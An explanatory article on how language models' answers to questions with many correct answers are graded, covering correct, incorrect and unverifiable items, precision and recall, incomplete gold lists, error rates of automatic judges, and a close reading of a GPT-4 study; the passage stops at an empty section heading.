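# Wrong and unverifiable answers from language models on questions with many correct answers

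## Questions with many correct answers, and what counts as a bad answer

A large language model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use these programs to look things up, and many of their questions have more than one correct answer, such as which animals live only in Australia or which foods are high in vitamin A but low in fat. The model replies with a list. Usually some items are right and some are wrong, and there may be others that even a careful fact-checker can't confirm or refute.

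Most research on factual errors has dealt with questions that have one answer. In *ListQA*, a test of 9,045 list questions, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) point out that most earlier tests ask for a single fact, such as the capital of Bhutan. One exception was *QAMPARI*, for which Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) collected questions like "What players were drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?", mainly to test how well systems could find and read the many paragraphs that hold the answers. In another, *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for lists from memory. Much of the vocabulary for errors on questions with many answers comes from that study.

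A bad answer takes more care to define when a question has many correct answers than when it has one. If a model lists thirty items, a grader has to judge each one and also consider what the model left out.

### How a model writes a list

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. When it reaches the fourth item of a list, the first three are part of the text it is continuing.

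In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and tracked which words' scores rose and fell at each layer. In the middle layers, attention, the component that moves information from one place in the text to another, carried the subject (such as the country's name) to the position where the next word was due. The other main component, the MLP, then raised the scores of all three answers, including any already listed. In the late layers, attention picked up the earlier answers and lowered their scores, and the MLPs strengthened this effect. The model then gives an answer that still scores well after it suppresses the earlier ones.

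However, Yan and Jia kept only the cases where all three answers were right. For Llama, they kept 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists, partly because they required answers to exactly match datasets that were sometimes out of date. The mechanism explains how a model lists three things it knows, but not what happens at item 40, when the familiar answers have run out.

All of this describes closed-book answering, in which the model relies on what it learned in training, without a search engine or any documents. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested nine models closed-book and then again with the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. The page raised every model's score, by 34 to 65 points out of 100. Most of the closed-book failures were therefore failures to recall facts, since the models could generally assemble a list when given the page, although the smallest ones still struggled.

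### Closed-ended, semi-open-ended and open-ended questions

A closed-ended question, such as "What is the capital of Bhutan?", has a small, fixed set of acceptable answers: yes or no, one option out of four, or a single fact. An open-ended question invites an explanation or an opinion, and no fact settles it. A clear example from *HalluScore*, a set of Arabic test questions (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), is "What is the color of happiness?"

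A semi-open-ended question lies between the two. It is a factual question with many correct answers, each of which can be judged by objective standards. A standard example is "Tell me a list of animals unique to Australia". When Wen and colleagues had a language model write such questions, they required each question to have several correct answers, which had to depend on real-world facts rather than the evaluator's taste and could not keep changing. They also started every question with "Tell me a list of" so that differences in phrasing would not affect the results.

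Not every question that asks for a list is semi-open-ended. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rejected "What are the top 10 vegan restaurants in New York City" because the answer depends on whose ranking you trust. They also added dates to questions whose answers might change. The answer to "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" changes whenever a branch opens, so they asked which locations opened from 2000 to 2024.

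Ambiguous questions can also have several defensible answers, but they are a different problem because the right answer depends on how the question is read. Another item in HalluScore is "Which side of the road should you drive on?" The answer is "left" if the driver is in Japan and "right" if the driver is in Egypt, and each answer is wrong under the other reading. A sensible reply asks which country is meant or gives an answer for each. AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020, uses the second approach, and *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test that enumerates interpretations. Neither approach helps with the question about Australian animals, because koala and wombat are both right under the same reading.

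The literature does not always keep this distinction clear. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, groups semi-open-ended questions with unclear ones as ambiguous knowledge, which it defines as knowledge that no human has. That seems a poor fit, because people do know answers to semi-open-ended questions. Zoologists know where wombats live, for example. Wen and colleagues add to the confusion by using "ambiguous answers" for the last quarter of the items in a model's list, meaning items in which the model has less confidence. "Tail answers" is a safer name, because it refers only to the items' position in the list.

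Right and wrong answers are easier to separate for "name one" questions. "Name an animal unique to Australia" has the same correct answers as the list question but asks for just one of them. The usual formal definition of a correct response suits this case well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, write F(q) for the set of all acceptable responses to a question q, whether there is one or many, and a response is right if it belongs to F(q). A question is easier to answer correctly when this set is larger. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports this pattern for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose accuracy rose with the number of correct answers even though most measures of its confidence fell.

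The same definition is too coarse for lists because it treats the whole list as one response. A list with 51 true items and one false one falls outside F(q), just as a list of entirely invented items does. Li and colleagues call the first case "partial correctness" but still count it as a failure. Measuring how bad a list is requires judging each item separately.

### Sets that somebody has listed and sets that nobody has

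Some list questions have a complete, published answer. The International Astronomical Union recognises 88 constellations, so any other answer to "What are the constellations?" is wrong, including the Big Dipper. Zhang and colleagues built their test from 1,183 questions with bounded answer sets like this one. The sets have between 5 and 161 members, with a median of 12, and come from scientific classifications, textbooks, government documents, official websites and, as a supplement, Wikipedia. The researchers left out topics on which the authorities disagree, such as territorial claims. A grader can use such a set to identify exactly which items in an answer are false and which are missing.

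Nobody has a complete list of the animals unique to Australia. Wen and colleagues guess that there are hundreds of correct answers, which must be far too low if insects count, and zoologists are still describing new species. An animal missing from a reference work may therefore still be a correct answer. The grader has to look for evidence for each animal the model names, and cannot work out what share of the full set the model found.

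Dates and categories in ListQA's questions keep the sets of correct items small, and its answers have 3 to 10 items, but each reference answer comes from a single Wikipedia table. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not check the tables for completeness against other sources, and they acknowledge that a model loses points for giving a correct item that is missing from the table.

Small changes of wording can change which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues write "unique to Australia" in their example question but "native to Australia" in the footnote explaining why a full answer set is so hard to build. They give the echidna as an example of a mistake that a model might make late in its list. The short-beaked echidna is native to Australia but also lives in New Guinea, so it is a wrong answer under the question's wording but a correct one under the footnote's.

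### Correct, incorrect and unverifiable

Each item in a list stands for a statement, which a grader has to judge. Under the Australian question, "echidna" stands for the statement that echidnas live in Australia and nowhere else. Wen and colleagues label an item correct if reliable sources support it, incorrect if they contradict it, and unverifiable if the available information does not settle the matter. They call both incorrect and unverifiable items from the model "unqualified answers". The labels a study uses for its counts are its ground truth, whether a person or a program assigned them. Wen and colleagues relied largely on a language model with internet access to assign theirs.

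One of their examples shows how the labels work and where they are weak. Asked for foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat, GPT-4 started with carrots and spinach and listed raspberries at number 46. Raspberries contain very little vitamin A, so that item is incorrect. GPT-4 did not list plantains, but a second model did, and the ground truth labels them correct. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about plantains directly, it replied that they contain vitamin A but not in very high amounts, which Wen and colleagues count as misinformation. But the standard isn't objective without a threshold for "rich", and the question doesn't include one, so two nutritionists could agree on every measurement and still label plantains differently.

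There are two arguments for counting unverifiable items together with wrong ones. The first is that readers cannot rely on either. The second is that a count of only contradicted items would miss items that are entirely made up. If a model invents a plausible name for a lizard, no source will contradict it, because there are no articles about a lizard that does not exist. A model could then improve its score by giving wrong answers that are harder to check.

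However, the evidence contradicts only the incorrect items. An unverifiable item may well be true, particularly near the end of a long list, where the answers are obscure and poorly documented. A quick search also leaves more items unverifiable than a thorough one, so the count partly reflects how thoroughly the grader searched. The two faults also need different fixes. An incorrect item should be removed, while an unverifiable one needs a source or a warning that it lacks support.

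Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different questions. If a list of 20 items has 4 that are incorrect and 3 that are unverifiable, then 7 items, or 35%, are of no use to a reader who needs to rely on them. The number that are actually false is between 4 and 7, or 20% to 35%, assuming the labels are right. A study that reports only the combined figure gives an upper limit on the number of false items, which readers can easily mistake for an estimate. Reporting the two counts separately avoids this and takes no extra work.

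### Omissions, hallucinations and hedged errors

An omission is a correct answer that the model fails to give, like the plantains. It is not an unqualified answer, since the model has asserted nothing, but it can still do harm if the reader assumes the list is complete. Zhang and colleagues give the example of diagnosis, where a doctor has to consider every plausible condition before comparing them, and missing one can lead to the wrong treatment.

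A model's false statements are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers disagree on what the word means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and finds that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also reports a survey of 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done this.

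The labels for list items resemble an older division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. That division works when the model has been given a document to summarise, but a closed-book list has no such document, so the grader has to choose a different reference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as an inaccurate internal picture of the world that becomes visible to the user, and says every evaluation should specify the reference "world" against which it judges. This advice suits list questions, because an item missing from one Wikipedia table is wrong in ListQA but could be correct for a grader who searches the whole web.

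Some wrong answers come with a warning, such as "possibly the echidna, though I am not certain". *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in detecting hallucinations in Arabic answers. Under its annotator guidelines, an unsupported or fabricated claim is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, while a wrong answer given with stated doubt is an error but not a hallucination. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction because a confident mistake gives the reader no cue to check it.

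The contest's first task combined two datasets that define hallucination differently. The guidelines for the second, HalluTruthQA, count a response as hallucinated if it contains any incorrect, fabricated or unsupported claim, with no exception for claims expressed with doubt. A hedged mistake could therefore count as a hallucination in one dataset and only an error in the other.

A false item counts as an "unqualified answer" whether the model states it flatly or with hesitation. This makes counting simpler but discards useful information, because a warning attached to one item shows the reader which item to check. A general remark that some items may be inaccurate is much less useful, since it applies equally to all of them. Some hallucinations are also not unqualified answers. Li and colleagues count true statements with no basis in the model's training data as hallucinations, on the view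 that the model got them right by accident, but in a list such a statement is a correct item.

The remaining term is the knowledge boundary, the limit of what a model reliably knows, beyond which it tends to make things up. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* distinguishes three such boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right under every phrasing people have tried. The parametric boundary contains the facts it gets right under at least one possible phrasing, and the universal boundary contains all human knowledge. A model gets a fact right if it assigns the correct answer a probability above some threshold.

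When Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 which vitamins raspberries are rich in, it named C, K, E and the B-complex and added that raspberries contain small amounts of vitamin A. So the model had the fact and still put raspberries on its list of foods rich in vitamin A. In the survey's terms, the fact lay inside the parametric boundary but outside the outward one. An unqualified wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Kim and colleagues propose a test that rewords the question in several equivalent ways and checks whether any version gets the right answer. If one does, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The test does not strictly apply here, because the question about raspberries is not a rewording of the question about foods, but both methods check whether the model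 answers correctly when asked differently.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a model's list matches a gold list, a reference set of correct answers fixed before the model is tested. Suppose the gold list has t answers and the model gives g items, of which c are correct. Precision (P) is c/g, the share of the model's items that are correct. Recall (R) is c/t, the share of the gold answers that the model gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to 2c/(g + t). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

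Here are four possible replies to a question with six correct answers:

| Items given | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 6 | 12 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first two replies contain the same two right answers, and the second scores higher because it lists nothing else. The last three replies all score 0.50, although they contain zero, six and twelve false items respectively. F1 counts a false item and a missing one as the same kind of fault, but a reader may not. Someone brainstorming might prefer the list of eighteen, while someone about to act on the list without checking it would be much better off with the list of two.

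On real questions too, an answer containing a falsehood can get a higher F1 score than one without. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give two examples. In the first, a model was asked which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. It named three of the four winners, missed *Kanarie*, and added *Wonderlus*, a 2017 nominee that did not win. Its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.75. In the second, a model was asked for the works by the singer Dua Lipa that were nominated for a choreography award, with the year of each. It gave two of the four, both correct, for a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. The second answer also got zero on ListQA's separate format score because the instructions call for at least three items, so a model that knows only two answers can raise its format score by padding the list.

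Recall and F1 both require a complete gold list. They are exact for the constellations but have no firm meaning for the Australian animals, where only precision can be used, provided that somebody has checked each item the model gave. If only items labeled "correct" count as correct, one minus precision is the share of unqualified answers. (The F1 that Wen and colleagues report is not comparable, because it measures the overlap of words between two sets of answers.) Researchers who use a gold list even when it may be incomplete have to decide how to label an item that is not on it. ListQA counts such an item as incorrect, along with any information that the grader cannot validate against the reference, so it has no unverifiable label.

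## How a list is checked against ground truth

A grader can check whether an item is correct by looking it up in a gold list or by searching for evidence about it. Gold lists produce wrong labels mainly because they omit some correct answers, while searches produce them when the grader overlooks or misreads the evidence.

### Gold lists and the answers missing from them

Suppose a model gives ten items, and six of them are on the gold list. If the grader marks the other four wrong, the model's precision is 0.6. But if two of those four are correct and missing from the list, only two are errors, and the real precision is 0.8. Counting absent items as wrong is sound only if the list is complete, as the list of 88 constellations is.

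Recall can err in the opposite direction. If the gold list in this example has eight entries, the measured recall is 6/8, or 0.75. But if there are twenty correct answers, the model's eight true items give a recall of 8/20, or 0.4.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with this problem since the early 2000s in TREC, its series of contests for search systems. The 2001 contest avoided it by asking for a fixed number of answers, as in "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?" (NIST's *List Task*, 2002). There were 25 such questions, according to NIST's *QA List Task*. The assessors chose each number so that the document collection held at least that many answers, which meant nobody had to know the total.

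By 2005 the questions no longer specified how many answers to give. Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, describe a contest with 93 list questions, such as which countries formally congratulated China on the return of Hong Kong. The correct answers were all those that appeared in a fixed collection of news articles. Thirty groups submitted 71 sets of answers. Assessors judged each answer, then combined the ones they accepted with those they had found while writing the questions. The resulting gold lists had 2 to 70 entries, with an average of 12.5.

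Pooling makes precision scores more reliable for the systems that take part, because a person checks every answer they give. Their recall is still overestimated if all of them and the assessor missed a correct answer. Scores are less reliable for a system built later, because the pool doesn't include correct answers that nobody gave in 2005. The assessors also credited only one of several equivalent answers, so a system that repeated itself lost precision.

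Judging every answer by hand takes a lot of work, so later datasets build their gold lists largely by program. For QAMPARI, Amouyal and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as "Barack Obama, received award, Nobel Peace Prize". A program collected all the answers to a question from these triples, such as everyone recorded as having received the Nobel Peace Prize. It then looked for a Wikipedia sentence to support each answer and dropped the answers without one. It kept a question if at least 80% of the answers survived, so a gold list could lose up to a fifth of its Wikidata entries. In a manual check, the filter had removed 70% of the false matches between facts and sentences, but also 7.5% of the correct ones. Crowd workers then reviewed 30,259 answers and confirmed 96.6% of them. This is good evidence that the listed answers are correct,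 but it doesn't show that the lists are complete.

Amouyal and colleagues checked whether their gold lists were missing correct answers. One of them spent 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions, searching for answers to add, and found at least one for 70% of the questions, with a median of 2 and a maximum of 16. Adding these answers to the lists raised the precision of the four systems the researchers rescored by about 5 or 6 percentage points, in one case from 34.6% to 40.6%. Recall rose for two systems and fell for the other two. Twelve minutes is not long for a question with dozens of answers, so the lists were probably missing more than the search found.

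The ranking of the systems did not change, and Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the original test set is safe to use. That is reasonable for comparing systems, since the missing answers lowered all their scores to a similar degree. The test set is less suitable for measuring how often a system is wrong, because that depends on the absolute scores.

Longer lists make the problem worse. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also draws on Wikidata, but its questions have 108.6 correct answers on average, with a median of 11. When a model has to answer without a set of candidates to choose from, the paper reports precision at 10, the share of the model's first ten answers that are on the gold list. It uses this measure because the full set may be too hard to enumerate, and because a person who asks for British footballers may only want some examples. Precision at 10 does not require the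 model to find every correct answer, but a British footballer missing from Wikidata still counts as an error.

Gaps in a database can also put false answers on a gold list. One RoMQA question asks for Western classical pianists who were not born in Paris, and the program finds them by removing people born in Paris from the set of pianists. If Wikidata has no birthplace for a pianist who was born in Paris, that pianist stays on the list.

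### How ListQA scores an answer

Even with a complete gold list, a grader has to recognise that "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" are the same team. Zhang and colleagues first use fixed rules to match items to their bounded sets, then ask a language model about only the unmatched items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use a more elaborate procedure for ListQA.

A program first parses the model's answer into items. Each item is a line that starts with a number and a period, plus any bulleted details underneath. The program ignores everything else. In one example, a model correctly named three college basketball teams but described how their seasons ended in a sentence after the list. The question had asked for those results as part of each item, so all three counted as incorrect.

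Next, the program has to decide which reference item to compare with each given item. It scores every possible pair by the words they have in common, using a measure called ROUGE-1, and then looks for the set of pairs with the highest total score in which no item appears twice. If s(i, j) is the score for given item i and reference item j, and x(i, j) is 1 when the program pairs them and 0 when it does not, the task is to

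maximise Σ s(i, j) · x(i, j), with at most one pair for each i and at most one for each j.

Finding the best one-to-one match between given and reference items is a linear assignment problem, which a standard algorithm solves exactly. Because the matching is one-to-one, a model can't earn credit twice by giving the same answer under two names. Matching also saves money, because a model judge has to compare only the matched pairs. With ten given items and ten reference items, that takes ten calls instead of the 100 needed to compare every combination.

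The judge, an open-weight model called GPT-OSS-120B, then receives the question and one pair at a time, and labels the given item correct or incorrect. Its instructions are to ignore spelling, capitals and word order, but to reject an item if any requested detail is wrong. They include an example question about which teams Tom Brady played for and when. "NE Patriots, 2000–2019" is marked correct, while the same team with a starting year of 2002 is marked incorrect, although nearly all the words match. The instructions are less consistent about extra details. The Patriots with the right dates are marked incorrect if the answer adds career statistics, because those can't be checked against the reference. Yet Malia Obama with her date of birth is marked correct as one of Barack Obama's children, although the reference gives only her name.

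The program marks any item in the model's answer that is left without a partner as incorrect and does not send it to the judge. It rejected *Wonderlus*, the film that a model wrongly listed among the winners of the Silwerskerm Award, in this way because the title has no word in common with any reference title. The program then computes precision, recall and F1 for each question and averages the F1 scores over all questions. For the 14.6% of questions that call for a particular order, a second version of the score pairs items by position. A model that named the first four winners of an award but swapped the first two would get 1.0 on the main score and 0.5 on this one.

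Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared the procedure with human grading of 3,313 items from 571 answers by three models. F1 scores based on the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.965 with those based on the human grades. The judge was slightly stricter, giving GPT-5.4 an average F1 of 0.328, compared with 0.349 from the human graders. A high correlation can hide a much larger bias, since a judge that halved every score would still correlate perfectly with the human graders. Agreement on single items is a more direct test, and the judge and the graders agreed on 92.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when it is perfect, was 0.793. The matching step produced only 10 wrong pairings.

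The scores are also stable. When the same judge graded three models' answers five times, no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges with as few as 4 billion parameters gave nearly the same scores as the large one.

None of these checks can detect a true item that is missing from the reference answers. The human graders used the same references as the judge, so both would mark such an item wrong. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also audited the references for 481 questions and found errors in 8 of them, or 1.7%, mostly because the question was ambiguous. But they compared each reference only with its source table, so the 1.7% is an estimate of how often the references misreport that table, not of how many true items ListQA counts as wrong.

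### Checking each item separately

There is no gold list of the animals unique to Australia, so somebody has to check each item. A widely used procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had three commercial systems of the time write biographies of 183 people. The study split each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and paid freelancers to check every fact against the English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. The method works well for lists because a list item is often already close to an atomic fact, but it is expensive. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and each biography cost about $4 to check. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers checked each fact, and they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

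Min and colleagues check whether a particular source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true in general, on the grounds that sources conflict and users should decide which one to trust. Their label "not-supported" therefore covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. They examined 30 claims with this label from Perplexity, a system that searches the web. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 were claims that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as an appearance by the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's mentions. Five were subjective, one was irrelevant, and one came from a page that contradicted itself. In the remaining 3, the freelancer had made a mistake, typically because the evidence was on a different page from the one about the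 person.

In a small sample of thirty examples from one system, fewer than half of the "not-supported" facts were plainly false, so one minus the score overstates how much of the text is false. The score also counts irrelevant statements against the system, and these made up nearly a tenth of all facts for ChatGPT.

Later methods keep parts of this scheme and change others. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open-source models, still checks only whether a source supports each fact, whereas Wen and colleagues separate contradicted items from unverifiable ones. The table shows how each method treats a true item that its reference doesn't support.

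| Method | Labels | Label for a true item without support |
|---|---|---|
| Voorhees and Dang | correct, not exact, not supported, incorrect | not supported |
| Min and colleagues | supported, not-supported, irrelevant | not-supported |
| *OpenFActScore* | supported or not | not supported |
| Wen and colleagues | correct, incorrect, unverifiable | unverifiable |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | correct, incorrect | incorrect |

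The TREC systems in the first row had to cite a document for each answer, and assessors marked an answer "not supported" when it was right but the document didn't back it up. In FActScore, the same label may mean that a claim is false.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

Because human checking is so expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic judge, which looks up Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to check whether they support each fact. They report an error rate below 2%. This is the difference between the judge's overall score and the overall score from people, not the share of facts it mislabeled, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that labeled facts at random would score every system at about 50%. For one of the three systems, which people scored at 42.5%, that would be an error of only 7.5 points, while one of the judges that looked up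 passages was off by 14.1 points.

ChatGPT labeled single facts more accurately than the other judge, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its overall scores were often too high. The other judge made more mistakes, but it wrongly accepted facts about as often as it wrongly rejected them, and its overall score was closer to the true one for two of the three systems. ChatGPT is therefore the better choice for deciding which items to delete from a list, though the other judge may be better for estimating how many are unsupported.

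More recent results show that single verdicts can be unreliable. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller and older model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each claim against passages from four European guidelines. The researchers reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker had flagged as refuted on its first pass. Of these, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. The checker was wrong about 235 others, while 50 claims followed a different source from the guideline and 37 matched a different version of it. Across the four set-ups tested for finding passages, the share of flags that were real hallucinations ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%.

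The checker did better on the claims it accepted. A physician who reviewed 100 of these without knowing the verdicts found few errors, and Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were bad (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). However, a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the real hallucinations, while three runs pooled together caught 71% to 80%. A second model judged 906 of the same claims and agreed with the checker on 74.2% of them (kappa 0.505).

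That is much worse than the 92.8% agreement between ListQA's judge and human graders. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures agreement between a model and people and the other between two models. But a difference in this direction is expected, because ListQA's judge only has to decide whether a short answer means the same thing as a reference answer, while a checker without a gold list has to find the right passage and then work out whether it contradicts the claim. A gold list makes judging easier, but gaps in the list cause errors of their own.

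### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall rate. Let sensitivity be the share of bad items that the judge flags, and specificity the share of good items that it passes. If the true rate of bad items is p, the judge correctly flags p × sensitivity of all items and wrongly flags (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate is the sum of the two. Solving for p gives

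true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests that miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

If a judge flags 40% of the items in a set of lists, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true share of bad items is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. For example, if 300 of 800 items are bad, the judge flags 270 of them and 50 of the 500 good ones, which makes 320, or 40%. If specificity is only 0.8 and sensitivity is still 0.9, the same observed 40% corresponds to a true share of 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%, which is almost nine points lower.

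An incomplete gold list works like a judge with low specificity. In the ten-item example, neither of the two false items was on the list, so its sensitivity was 1. Six of the eight true items were on it, so its specificity was 0.75. The formula corrects the observed error rate of 40% to 0.15/0.75, or 20%, which matches the real precision of 0.8.

The formula also shows why half of a checker's flags can be wrong even if it seldom misjudges a good claim. If 100 of 2,000 claims are bad, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 90 bad claims and 95 good ones, so only 49% of its flags are right. The 47% that Masimov and colleagues report for flagged claims is therefore compatible with a checker that passes nearly all good claims, provided that bad ones are rare. That figure would not carry over to lists in which a third of the items are bad, because a larger share of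 the flags would be right.

False alarms distort the results more when a study counts the questions whose answer contains at least one bad item. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each good item with a probability of 10%, and its mistakes are independent. In a list of ten good items, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so an almost perfect model could score very badly. The formula above does not correct this count, because it applies to single items.

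The correction also can't identify which labels are wrong, because it adjusts only the total. It magnifies random error too. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a margin of 3 points on the observed rate becomes 4.3 points on the corrected one. If the observed rate is lower than 1 − specificity, the corrected rate is negative, which usually means that the specificity was measured on a different kind of item. This mismatch could easily occur with long lists, because a judge tested on koalas and wombats will probably do worse on an obscure skink near the end of the list, for which there is less evidence to find. The best way to measure sensitivity and specificity is to have people check a random sample of both the flagged and the passed items from the lists in question.

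### Items that are hard to label

All of this assumes that each item has a true label that the judge can get right or wrong. For some items the label is hard to find, and a few items don't have one.

The echidna is a wrong answer to the question about animals unique to Australia because it also lives in New Guinea. A search for echidnas and Australia returns plenty of evidence that they live there, and a grader who stops at that point will mark the item correct. One reliable source that places echidnas in New Guinea is enough to refute the item, but confirming that an animal is unique to Australia requires a source that describes its whole range. A gold list can contain the same error if its compiler started from a list of native animals. Splitting the item into two atomic facts, that echidnas live in Australia and that they live nowhere else, exposes the error, but the grader must require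 both to be true. Averaging the two scores would give the echidna half a point.

A question asking for foods "rich in vitamin A" sets no threshold, so better research can't settle which borderline foods qualify. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and *OpenFActScore* keeps that assumption, but it fails for any food with a moderate amount of the vitamin. The correction formula doesn't help either, because these foods have no true label. A model judge may also apply different thresholds to plantains and raspberries without either appearing in its output. The simplest remedy is to put the threshold in the question, for example as a share of the recommended daily amount per 100 grams. For questions already in use, a study can give borderline items a separate label and report the error rate with and without them.

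Other items are correct only at certain times. Before 2005, TREC's assessors judged an answer as of the date of the document that the system cited. As Voorhees and Dang explain, "Ronald Reagan" was a correct answer to "Who is the President of the United States?" if the document was from 1987, even though later documents in the collection named other presidents. In 2005 the assessors began to use the time frame implied by the question or its series. For 2006, the organisers decided that a present-tense question would refer to the date of the last document in the collection.

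Gold lists also go out of date. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who found outdated reference answers for 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular datasets. Lists go out of date more easily than single answers because one change makes the whole list wrong. If each entry independently has a 2% chance of going out of date within a year, a list of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one outdated entry by the end of that year. ListQA's dated questions guard against this, with answers valid as of December 31, 2024. Item-by-item checking avoids stale lists, but the checker may consult a newer source than the one the model learned from, as with the 37 claims that matched another version of a heart guideline. A doctor working from the current guideline would want to know about all of them, but such mismatches are a different kind of error from fabrication.

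## How often GPT-4 gave unqualified answers, and what the percentages mean

Wen and colleagues posted the first version of their GPT-4 study in May 2024 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in late 2023, so their results describe a system that is now several generations old. They labelled only part of each list. In that part, 40.15% of the answers were unqualified, and 82.90% of the questions had at least one unqualified answer. Neither figure is the error rate of a whole list.

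### The questions

The dataset has 953 questions. According to *LLM KnowledgeBoundary* (Wen, Tian and colleagues, 2024), the notes released with the data, GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answers. The researchers first asked it for subjects that a teacher could test students on. Then, posing as a professor of each subject, they asked for challenging questions and promised a $100 tip for a perfect set. Every question had to follow the "Tell me a list of" template, combine several conditions and have clear boundaries. It could not include specific numbers or vague words such as "popular" and "important".

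The paper reports 32 subjects, although its appendix names 34 or 35, depending on how you read a missing comma. Some subjects have many more questions than others. Food and diet accounts for 5.67% of the dataset, or about 54 questions, and literature for 1.68%, or about 16.

The conditions make these questions harder than most that people ask. In one, GPT-4 had to name deserts that an ancient sea once covered, and in another, women writers of the Victorian era whose work focuses on social reform. Wen and colleagues wanted difficult questions because they were looking for the limits of GPT-4's knowledge. Their percentages are therefore not estimates of how often GPT-4 erred in everyday use, and are probably higher than that rate.

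GPT-4 also broke the rule against vague words. One question asks for "famous" lighthouses on islands in the Atlantic, and the question about vitamin A asks for foods that are "rich" in it. The paper doesn't mention anyone checking the questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had 44 people write the questions and reference answers for ListQA, and a second person check each one. The checkers passed 39% without comment and sent back 51% for small corrections, mostly to spelling or phrasing. The researchers discarded the other 10%. If people working from detailed guidelines needed that much correction, GPT-4's unreviewed questions probably include quite a few that have no clear answer.

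### Three rounds of asking

The researchers asked GPT-4 each question, such as "Tell me a list of animals unique to Australia", and then asked twice for more answers, each time showing the model all its earlier replies. They combined the three replies to each question into one list. These lists had 52 answers on average.

The researchers expected GPT-4 to start with the answers it was most confident about, so they labelled only the tail, meaning the last quarter of each list. The tail averaged 13 answers per question, or about 12,400 of the 49,600 answers in total. They call the first three quarters "common-sense answers" and do not report how many were correct.

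It is not entirely clear which answers the percentages cover. The paper's two examples of unqualified answers from GPT-4 both come too early to be tail answers. Raspberries are number 46 of 78 on the vitamin A list, and Sand Island Light is number 46 of 97 on the list of lighthouses. The researchers may have labelled some earlier answers as well, but the paper does not explain this.

### Copilot's labels and the human reviewers

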